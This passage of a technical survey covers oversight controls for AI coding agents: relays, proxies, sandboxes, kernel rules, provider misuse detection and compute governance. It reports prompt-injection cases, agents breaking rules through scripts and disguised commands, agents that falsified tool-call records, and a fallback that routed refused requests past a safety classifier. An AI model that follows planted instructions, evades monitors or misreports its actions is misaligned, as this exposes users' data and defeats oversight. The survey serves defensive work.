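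The relay's trusted path is 851 lines of code, short enough for a client to review. To test this, the researchers planted ten separate violations of the design in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten, Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. An operator trying to hide a violation would presumably make it harder to find than these.

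For small requests, AEGIS adds a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds, of which 3.7 would occur if the same relay ran without an enclave. The delay grows to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB request. Requests can reach that size in long jobs if the agent resends its whole history each time, but the delay is still short compared with the time a model takes to reply.

In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues define. It doesn't cover the following:

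- **A dishonest provider.** The provider still receives the request in plain form and could alter its own reply.
- **A harmful request from the model itself.** If the model asks for a push to the main branch, the relay delivers that tool call faithfully.
- **Hardware side channels.** An attacker may be able to extract secrets from an enclave through physical access or by observing how the processor behaves.

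The host can also record the size and timing of the encrypted pieces. Xie and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed text from such traces of streamed replies, and note that a router's operator is especially well placed to do this.

AEGIS wouldn't have fully contained malware like LiteLLM's either. Malicious code on the host couldn't read the conversations, but it could still steal the provider credentials, which AEGIS stores there. On a developer's laptop, the malware would have worked just as it did without AEGIS.

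### Whether a sealed proxy can also enforce rules

AEGIS treats the relay's operator as the attacker, whereas an organisation runs an oversight proxy to see what its agents do. A single relay can't both hide traffic from its operator and let that operator inspect it.

If two different parties are involved, the organisation can use both:

```
harness --> organisation's proxy --> AEGIS router --> model provider
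            reads and checks         cannot read
```

The organisation's proxy runs the helper program and sends only approved requests to the outside router. Replies come back through the sealed relay, and the proxy checks them before passing them to the harness. This arrangement lets the organisation keep its oversight while revealing little to the outside operator.

The conflict remains if the organisation's own administrators shouldn't read everything, or if it wants to buy oversight as a service. In principle, the policy check could run inside the enclave and release only its verdicts. Attestation would then assure developers that the operator can't browse their prompts, and assure the security team that the check is the one it approved. AEGIS has no such checker, and verifying one would take considerably more work:

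| What users must verify | Faithful relay | Policy checker in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| The program | 851 lines that copy messages | A parser for each provider's format, plus the rules |
| What the operator learns | Sizes, timing and token counts | The same, plus every verdict |
| Memory between requests | None | Needed for rules about the order of events |
| When to repeat the review | When the relay changes | When the relay, a parser or a rule changes |

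If the judge is a language model, attestation could prove which model is running. But nobody could work out from the model's billions of parameters how it will judge a command, so users would have to rely on tests.

Xie and colleagues also warn that if attested code alters messages, the attestation no longer shows that the client's exact request reached the provider. A checker could avoid this by either refusing messages or passing them on unchanged, but then it could not replace a password with a substitute.

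The proxy's rules can leak information. An operator could add a rule that flags any prompt containing the word "resign" and learn which developers are thinking of leaving, without reading any conversations. The rules would therefore have to be part of the measured program, or at least appear in the public log, and developers would need a chance to object before a new rule took effect.

Rules about the order of actions raise a further problem because the checker has to know what happened earlier in the job, such as whether the tests passed. AEGIS keeps no data between requests, partly because a dishonest host could restart an enclave with an old copy of its saved data. A checker could instead work out the order from the history in each request, unless the provider stores that history itself or has compacted it.

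Finally, someone has to review the alerts, and in the earlier example of rare harmful calls, nearly all the alerts were false. If each alert unlocks the conversation behind it, every false alarm lets a reviewer read a harmless conversation. The enclave could release only the flagged tool call, but a reviewer who sees only `./scripts/check.sh` can't tell whether the alert is justified.

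## Controls in the harness, operating system and network

With a record of what `./scripts/check.sh` started, the reviewer could see at once whether an alert about it was justified. The laptop and the code server can both supply such a record, and controls on them can also block the push. An organisation can use these controls instead of a proxy or together with one.

| Control | What it receives | What it can stop | What it lacks |
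|---|---|---|---|
| Harness permission check | Tool name, arguments, session, the developer's answers | A tool call before it runs | What a command does once it has started |
| Sandbox | File and network access by the processes inside | Access to anything outside the permitted files and addresses | The purpose of an access |
| Forced egress | The destination of each outgoing connection, and the content if it decrypts | Connections that avoid the approved intermediary | Anything that stays on the machine |
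| Kernel-level control | Processes, files and connections, with their history | Single operations, including those inside scripts | The task and the name of the tool |
| Permissions at the service | The account and the operation it requests | A forbidden operation, whatever led to it | The task, and data sent anywhere else |

### Permission checks and sandboxes

A permission check in the harness receives nearly the same text as a proxy, plus the developer's answer to each prompt. It is also fast. In Shaw's measurements, the median decision took 44 milliseconds through a coding agent's hook and 55 through a network proxy.

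The harness runs on the developer's laptop and reads settings from the project it is working on. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code ran code before the developer had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, a repository's settings file defined a hook that Claude Code ran on startup. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the developer trusts the folder. A proxy on another machine doesn't have this problem because it never loads the repository's settings.

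A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command's processes can use, so its limits also apply to scripts. Claude Code's sandbox allows reading, limits writing to the workspace, and denies network access by default. Anthropic reports that agents inside it trigger 84% fewer permission prompts.

Sandboxes differ in strength. A container shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but its isolation can also prevent an organisation's other security tools from inspecting what runs inside. Customers asked Anthropic why their monitoring software couldn't inspect Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine. The software could detect the virtual machine only as a single process, not the activity inside it. A kernel-level control has to run inside the same virtual machine as the agent's commands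 to monitor or block them.

For the billing agent, a sandbox with no network access would stop both the push hidden in `check.sh` and the permitted push to `fix-invoice-total`. If the organisation allows connections to the code server, both pushes succeed, because a rule that filters by address can't distinguish between branches. The sandbox also can't hide the secrets file, because the tests need it.

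### Forced egress and credential placement

A harness can bypass a model-API proxy if only a setting tells it to use one. Environment variables that name a proxy have this weakness, because some programs ignore them and connect directly. Anthropic's deployment guide describes a stricter setup, in which the agent runs in a container with no network and the only way out is a local socket that leads to a proxy on the host. Name lookups and direct connections fail there, so a program that ignores the proxy setting can't connect.

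If the organisation also keeps the provider's key only at the proxy, an agent can't call the provider directly unless it gets a key from somewhere else. The two measures therefore block different calls:

| Arrangement | Direct call on the company's account | Direct call on another account |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy address in the settings, key on the laptop | Works | Works |
| Key only at the proxy | Fails | Works |
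| Key only at the proxy, forced egress with the provider's address allowed | Fails | Works |
| Key only at the proxy, forced egress with only the proxy able to reach the provider | Fails | Fails |

The third arrangement failed in Claude Cowork. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, and the product needs access to Anthropic's API. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying that machine's own session token.

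OpenShell, the sandbox that Singh and Srinivasa tested, supports the fourth arrangement. According to NVIDIA's *Inference Routing*, it gives the agent a local address for model calls. A router behind that address removes any credentials the sandbox supplied, adds the real ones and forwards the request to the configured model. OpenShell treats calls to other providers as ordinary network traffic, which the organisation can block. The file and process rules are fixed when the sandbox starts. An administrator can change the network and model rules while it runs, and a mistake in those changes could let the agent bypass the proxy.

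A proxy misses some activity even when agents are required to use it. An agent can call a model inside the sandbox without using the network, a script already on the disk can run without calling a model, and an allowed service may call its own model. The sandbox's limits also don't apply to software that runs outside it. Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop and local tool servers out of the virtual machine to make the product more reliable, and only the code the agent executes still runs inside.

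Anthropic's guide warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the allowlist. It adds that the standard sandbox proxy doesn't decrypt traffic and relies on the server name the client supplies, so a program may be able to reach a host that isn't on the list.

Forced egress is nonetheless the best defence when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup but told it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A judge at the API boundary that checks whether the user requested an action would probably have approved this one. Blocking the server's address at the network would stop the credentials from being sent, whatever the judge decided.

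### Permissions at the service

The organisation can also take the code server's credential off the laptop. The hidden push in `check.sh` would then fail because the script couldn't log in. Permitted pushes would go through a tool outside the sandbox that adds the credential. The gateway that Pogorelec describes does this for GitHub. But an administrator has to tie each gateway key to a profile, otherwise the key's holder can name any profile.

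The simplest way to protect the main branch is still a setting on the code server that rejects the agent's pushes to it. But the server can apply a stricter rule to the agent only if the agent has its own account. Anthropic had this problem with Cowork, whose requests look like any other client's to Anthropic's servers. Each Cowork session therefore has its own limited token, which can be revoked without affecting the user's.

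The code server can't enforce the other two rules as written. A commit happens on the laptop, so the server can at most run the tests after a push and refuse to merge a failing branch. It could search pushed files for the database password, but it can't control data sent elsewhere.

### ActPlane: rules in the kernel

Between the command and the service, a kernel-level control can follow what each process does. ActPlane, the system whose authors surveyed projects' rules, uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small verified programs inside the kernel. Adapted to the billing program, its version of the tests rule would look like this:

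```
source AGENT = exec "claude"
rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run pytest, then commit again."
```

The condition `exits 0` refers to the test program's exit code. ActPlane enforces such a rule as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a privileged process loads the enforcement engine and the organisation's rules. The agent can't alter either.
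2. A compiler turns each rule into a compact table for the kernel. A language model can write the rules, and in one test it produced rules that compiled for all 607 policies, at about 3 cents each.
3. The engine checks events at the points where the kernel starts processes, handles files and opens connections.
4. For rules about data, the engine passes labels between files and processes, as in the earlier debug-log example.
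5. When an operation matches a rule, the engine blocks it in advance, kills the process just afterwards, or only sends a notice. The author of the rule chooses which.
6. The harness passes the rule's stated reason to the model, so the agent can correct itself.

An agent can add rules for itself while it runs, for instance to restrict a sub-agent. The kernel rejects any change that would weaken a rule set at a higher level.

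To evaluate ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real repositories and had a coding agent produce five runs for each. In three runs, the agent broke the rule directly, through a script, or behind a command that looked harmless. In the other two, it obeyed the rule but came close to breaking it. A violation counted as resolved if the control caught it and the agent then complied.

| Control | Violations resolved (of 114) | Obedient runs wrongly stopped (of 76) |
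|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks labels between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without stated reasons | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three other methods, and 3.2 times as many as its own engine without reasons. Its lead came mainly from scripts and disguised commands. The tool-call methods caught almost none of the disguised commands.

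Both versions of ActPlane detected about three quarters of the violations, but the agent complied after 97.7% of detections when the refusal gave reasons and after only 31.4% when it did not. A proxy's refusals should therefore also name the rule and explain how to satisfy it.

ActPlane wrongly intervened in nearly a quarter of the runs where the agent complied, almost always because a rule was too broad. The rate should be lower in ordinary work, since these runs were designed to resemble violations. After a model revised the rules once, ActPlane caught 26 of the 28 violations it had missed. The model had been given the missed runs, so this result shows that the rules are easy to repair but doesn't measure how well they would work on new cases.

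A second test used 361 workplace tasks whose instructions required something unsafe, such as sending out credentials. Without ActPlane, the agent did the unsafe thing in 106 tasks, and ActPlane prevented 78 of those, or 74%. A model wrote the rules from each task's description, which often named the harmful act. It would not have that information about instructions that an attacker plants in a file. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

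With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and a compilation of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements.

ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents, and it doesn't cover side channels or attackers who have taken over the kernel or can load eBPF programs. A rule about the program `git` misses a different program that does the same job, although that program's file writes and connections still go through the kernel. In the second test, ActPlane missed some uploads and database changes because they happened inside a service, where it had no hooks. Deployment may also take some work. Toyoda and colleagues, who found gaps in ActPlane's coverage, could load it on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

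### Tether: run first, commit later

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lets a command run before deciding whether to allow its effects. It gives the command a disposable layer over the file system, so its changes don't reach the real files. It records the command's system calls and holds each network request at a local proxy. It uses these records to infer simple actions, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows them, Tether sends the requests and keeps the changes. Otherwise it discards both. For `check.sh`, Tether could hold `git`'s connection at the proxy before anything reaches the code server.

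Their main example has a sensitive inventory, a harmless status report, and an outside site to which the agent may upload the report:

| Command | Verdict | Label on the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Allowed | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Allowed | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Refused | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a check that looks at one command at a time can't distinguish them. A proxy that kept a record of earlier commands could use the copy to distinguish them, but not if a script had made the copy.

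Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, some with a hidden attack, and compared Tether with the permission checker in Claude Code's auto mode:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy as text | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

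The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. It excludes background processes and database operations, which Tether can block but can't follow in detail. The researchers also classify 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other as attacks or tasks that can be judged only by reading the content, such as a malicious change to a file the agent is allowed to edit. They refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so a new policy would probably do worse at first.

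Of the 74 false alarms, 17 came from broad searches that opened secret files along with everything else. Tether then assumed that the agent had learned the secrets.

The policy is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of it, including that secret data never leaves the local network. These proofs depend on Tether inferring the right actions from the system calls. An adversarial agent at first found gaps in this inference and succeeded in 40% of its attempts, but after two rounds of fixes it succeeded in none. Tether isn't yet ready for use on a developer's laptop, because its tracing is slow and it decrypts HTTPS only for services that the test environment imitates.

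### AgentSight: matching messages to events

ActPlane and Tether can both detect what a command did, but neither uses the conversation to determine why the agent ran it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the conversation with a record of system activity. It captures model traffic without a proxy by attaching to the encryption library inside the agent's process and copying messages just before encryption or just after decryption. Separate kernel probes record new processes, opened files and connections.

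AgentSight matches the two streams in three ways:

- **Process lineage.** It follows each process back to the agent that started it, directly or through other processes.
- **Time.** It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model reply.
- **Arguments.** It compares file names, addresses and commands in the reply with those in the kernel events.

A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for suspicious behaviour. In a staged attack, a project's instructions led an agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly identified an attack. In another case, it found an agent repeating the same failed search. These are demonstrations and did not measure detection or false alarm rates. On three coding tasks, AgentSight increased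 running time by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%.

AgentSight only observes, so it can't stop the upload it reports. It also runs on the agent's machine and has to identify the encryption library the harness uses. A proxy gets the same messages whichever library the harness uses and can withhold a reply, but it needs another source for the kernel events.

### The secrets rule with both records

Consider again the run in which the billing tests write the database settings to a debug log. Suppose the organisation has a proxy and a kernel control that tracks labels. An illustrative combined record might look like this:

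| Time | Proxy's log | Kernel control's record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04:12.1 | Reply requests `pytest` | |
| 10:04:12.3 | | Harness starts `pytest`, which reads the secrets file |
| 10:04:19.8 | | `pytest` writes `debug.log`, which gets the label |
| 10:04:20.0 | Request reports `42 passed` | |
| 10:04:24.5 | Reply requests a commit of all new files | |
| 10:04:24.7 | | `git` reads `debug.log`, and the repository gets the label |
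| 10:04:31.2 | Reply requests a push to `fix-invoice-total` | |
| 10:04:31.4 | | Labelled `git` process tries to reach the code server; blocked |

The kernel control records the effect and can block the connection on its own, but its record alone might suggest that someone was stealing the password. The proxy's log shows that the developer asked for a test to be fixed, that the agent never opened the secrets file, and that it was pushing to a permitted branch. The reviewer can conclude that the agent included a log file in the commit by accident. The right response is to remove the file from the commit and stop the tests from logging the settings.

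The reviewer still has to open the log to check whether it contains the password. Because ActPlane's labels only accumulate, whoever wrote the rule may have to clear the repository's label before the agent can push again.

The harness reads the output of `pytest`, so it may acquire the label too, and the kernel control would then block its next request to the model. To prevent this, the organisation has to exempt the connection to the proxy. The proxy can search the exempted requests for the password, while the kernel control covers every other destination. The search would miss an encoded copy, so the exempted connection remains less well protected than the others.

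Matching the two records is harder here than in AgentSight, which collects both on one machine. The proxy and the laptop have separate clocks, and a half-second difference between them could match an event to the wrong reply. Even if the clocks agreed, timing would be unreliable for long commands. In `check.sh`, the push runs after all the tests, perhaps minutes after the reply, and only process lineage connects the push to the reply. Lineage also distinguishes two agents that run `pytest` at the same moment.

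The harness could make this easier by attaching the tool call's identifier to each process it starts. guardscope does something similar for calls to tool servers, where the request carries identifiers. However, the agents in the OpenAI incident falsified records of tool calls, so an identifier from the harness needs to be checked against the kernel's record of which process started which.

If the agent prints the secrets file, the password reaches the model, which could include it in a web search that the provider runs. That search produces no event on the laptop for the kernel to record, and the proxy usually receives the query too late to block it. The proxy can refuse requests that offer the model provider-run tools, but once it allows them, only the provider can stop the search.

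## Controls at the model provider and in computing hardware

A model provider receives calls from every customer's agents. It can stop a web search that runs on its own servers, and it can also cut off an entire account. Models run on specialised chips in data centres, and governments have tried to control AI through the companies that make those chips or rent them out. Both kinds of control reach people whom an organisation's proxy does not, such as a developer using a personal account or a company that trains its own model.

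### What a provider can detect

A provider can compare traffic across all its accounts, while a proxy receives only one organisation's traffic. The provider also has the raw reasoning that customers normally can't read. Comparing traffic matters most when each message looks harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictional people on a network of dating apps. In two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.4 million messages in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. The studio was charging customers to talk to software it advertised as human, but its instructions read like ordinary role-play and no single exchange revealed the deception. A judge that read one message at a time, at the provider or in a proxy, would probably have allowed nearly all of them.

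Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In that period, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. Users never appealed more than 96% of the bans, so the 11% is not an error rate. The total covers both chat users and API customers, and includes people banned only for connecting from an unsupported country, so it is not a count of dangerous users.

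Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers fewer cases but gives a better idea of what a provider can learn. It examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Attackers used Claude to prepare attacks on 560 of these accounts, for example by writing malware, and on 54 to move around inside a network they had already broken into. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to skill. The clearest sign of a dangerous attacker was a harness, the software built around the model to chain the stages of an attack together. The harness runs on the attacker's own machines, so a provider has to infer its presence from the API calls.

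OpenAI (2025) reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts whose users hid their location with VPNs and wrote social media posts while posing as ordinary people. It adds that Chinese strategy for such operations emphasises open-weight models running locally, which no provider can monitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work, so each provider may have only part of the evidence.

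The provider sees no more of what happens on the billing agent's laptop than the proxy does, so it would also miss the push inside `check.sh`. It has no reason to object even to an explicit `git push origin main`, because many developers use that command every day. The rule against it is the organisation's own, and the provider learns of it only if someone has written it into the agent's instructions.

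### Suspended accounts and new ones

Suspending an account stops every later reply to it, which is a much stronger measure than blocking one message. But people can open new accounts. The largest recent examples come from distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of doing it to Claude covertly, and gives these figures for five of them:

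| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

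At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 860 per account. A busy coding agent could plausibly make that many calls, so the volume from one account wouldn't be enough to reveal the campaign. Anthropic looks for signs that accounts belong to the same reseller network and tries to trace the network to an organisation. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic says the transcripts helped train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Claude's hidden reasoning is harder to obtain than the rest of a reply, but Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to make Claude restate it.

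Over ten days, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. A customer's proxy would have recorded only the calls to Moonshot. DeepSeek did the same with selected users of coding harnesses, including Claude Code. If the billing organisation had been one of those users, Anthropic, a provider it hadn't chosen, would have received its source code through an account in someone else's name.

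In one case, attackers stole an organisation's AI credential and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The provider's records would show the victim's account making those calls. If an organisation routes all its agents through one proxy with one credential, a suspension would stop every agent at once. The provider also can't necessarily tell apart the developers using that credential, although the proxy can.

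Providers have begun to check who their customers are. Anthropic can require identity verification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that trying to use certain capabilities may also trigger a check, and that an outside company, Persona, runs the checks. Users provide the minimum identifying information that Anthropic requires, including a government-issued photo ID. The check identifies the account holder, who may not be the person sending the prompts. One account that Anthropic investigated was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

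### Data retention and monitoring exemptions

To find a pattern across many requests, a provider has to store them or examine them together some other way. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider stores no prompts or replies once it has answered. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but it is also useful to customers who want to hide misuse.

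Anthropic found a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, partly through a zero-retention service. In May 2026, Anthropic's safety classifier blocked a request connected with research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to another company's model, so the researchers could still ask the same question there. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days.

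Anthropic has since tightened its retention rules for its strongest models. Its *Covered Models* sets a 30-day minimum for the Fable and Mythos models, on the grounds that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. The API rejects calls to Claude Fable 5 from organisations whose settings don't allow this. Some eligible customers are temporarily exempt while Anthropic introduces a system that keeps the monitoring data in storage the customer controls. Even under zero retention, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep for up to two years any conversations that its automated systems flag.

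OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their content from its abuse-monitoring logs. It reserves the right to withdraw this exemption for particular models and customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a way to monitor exempt customers:

1. The customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. In a planned alternative, OpenAI stores it in encrypted form and only the customer has the keys.
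2. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI's staff receive its category and severity, but not the conversation.
4. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content, for example to appeal.

This resembles the sealed policy checker an organisation might want for its own proxy, and has the same weakness. OpenAI's staff can't check for themselves whether an alert is right, so they depend on the customer's cooperation or the automated system's accuracy.

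Microsoft has offered a comparable exemption for Azure OpenAI customers who can't allow it to store and review their prompts. In return for an exemption, OpenAI makes the customer responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. An exempt organisation therefore needs a proxy more, because the proxy's log may be the only complete record of its agents' requests.

### Compute as a means of control

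All of these measures depend on a provider that wants to cooperate. Proposals to govern compute, the processing power used to train and run models, are partly meant for developers that don't. The best-known case for them is *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, so governments can detect large collections of them, count them and deny them to particular buyers. A few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. Governments could use their influence over this supply to learn who is developing large models, direct chips towards some uses and enforce rules.

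Since then, governments have adopted some of these ideas and dropped others:

| Measure | What it does or would do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Makes developers report training runs above 10^26 operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US rule for cloud companies, proposed in January 2024 | Makes them identify foreign customers and report some large training runs | Still a proposal at the end of 2025 |
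| US AI diffusion rule (January 2025) | Limits chip exports by country | The Trump administration announced its repeal in May 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk | Duties for such models began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Sets transparency and safety duties for developers of models above 10^26 operations | Took effect in January 2026 |
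| US Chip Security Act | Requires a way to verify where advanced chips are | Pending in December 2026 |

Cloud companies would check customers much as banks do. They would identify each customer and report unusually large jobs. They already bill by chip and by hour, so they can notice, without reading the customer's data, when thousands of linked chips run for months.

The Chip Security Act aims to stop the smuggling of chips to China. The draft allows inspections of facilities, assurances from companies, or location signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives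 told him privately that they could do it, though they never put this in writing.

A trusted server can set an upper limit on its distance from a chip by timing the chip's reply. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, since the delay covers the trip in both directions. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because an ordinary network fault can also cause a delay. The method works only if nobody extracts the key and uses it to answer from another machine.

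Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* reported on 3 December 2026 that Congress was still considering location trackers and closer oversight of chip exports, and might attach these measures to the annual defence bill. The head of an advocacy group estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. None of the measures Marketplace described would make a chip report what it is computing.

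More ambitious designs would limit how chips are connected or check what they are used for. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting how many other chips each chip can connect to, so that nobody could assemble a large training cluster without permission. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check declared training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in their memory, and developers would keep records of each run. Inspectors would then check that the fingerprints from a sample of chips match declared runs. Attestation, which an API relay can already use to prove what program it runs, could provide some of the evidence.

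Monitoring the network inside a data centre would be less intrusive. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a server that answers customers mostly receives and sends text. A monitor could measure the volume of traffic without reading its contents. But training and serving have become harder to tell apart, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding success, and generating those attempts looks a lot like serving customers.

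### Whether dangerous uses need much compute

In December 2026, Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, attributes the statement to Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, who added that many took far less. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Most of these models would therefore fall below both the old and new American thresholds. California's law would still cover Anthropic if even one of its models exceeded the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so many of the models probably still exceed it.

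backslashN argues that this is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since a developer might reach dangerous capabilities with a cluster too small for anyone to watch. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement concerns *most* models, so the strongest ones may have used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 needed about 3 × 10^26 operations and that techniques discovered since then give a threefold saving. If he is right, matching that model would still take about 10^26.

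That is a lot of computing, as a rough calculation shows. An H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run:

```
chip-hours = 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million

with 30,000 chips:  about 96 days
with 10,000 chips:  about 290 days
with  1,000 chips:  about 8 years
```

Anthropic's statement means that a fixed threshold gets weaker over time, not that a small group can train a leading model today. If the computation needed fell threefold two more times, training the same model would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which 10,000 of these chips could perform in about a month.

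Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many ordinary models as well. They could also measure something closer to capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, but notes that it doesn't reflect the later stage in which a model learns to write code or solve scientific problems. Only the company can measure its loss, whereas the main attraction of compute is that an outsider can estimate it from the company's chips and electricity use.

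Distillation also weakens the premise, because it lets a developer copy much of a model's ability with far less computing power. A country that can't buy enough chips may still be able to collect enough of a model's answers to train its own model. Chip controls therefore depend partly on providers keeping distillers out, which they have so far done only imperfectly.

All of this concerns training. Using a trained model takes very little compute by comparison. In the providers' reports, the agents that attacked companies or wrote propaganda used models that someone else had already trained. A small local model, which takes even less compute, is enough to break one of the billing agent's rules.

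### Whether compute is concentrated and detectable

Advanced chip manufacturing is as concentrated as Sastry and colleagues describe, and a site with 30,000 of these chips is hard to hide because it draws so much power. Individual chips are easier to hide, and Congress is considering location checks because sellers lose track of where chips go after export.

Renting chips also separates the owner from the user. Cloud companies checking their customers would encounter the same false identities and front companies that AI providers do. MiniMax, another of the companies Anthropic accuses, ran its own access service through a shell company with no obvious links to its parent.

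For now, cloud companies can spot a large training run more easily than AI providers can spot a large amount of ordinary use. The chips in a training run have to exchange updates constantly, so splitting a large run among hundreds of small rentals would slow it down badly. But millions of separate model requests can be spread across thousands of fake accounts with no loss of speed, because no request needs to wait for another. Methods for training over slower connections are improving, so this advantage may shrink.

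### Whether the use of compute can be classified

To enforce a rule about dangerous training, someone must determine what each chip is being used for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log all its workloads in a database. Each entry would give the type of work, the user, the model, the kind of chip and the number of chip-hours. The company would then publish the share of its computing that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when a company slows its research.

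They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. They estimate that further auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If this means that a company with 100,000 H100s could mislabel 6,000 of them, those chips could perform about 7.6 × 10^25 operations in a year at the rate assumed above, more than some of the Claude models of 2026 apparently needed.

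Anthropic has started to publish figures of this kind voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute and describes a plan to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. Such access would make mislabelling harder, but it also depends on the company's consent.

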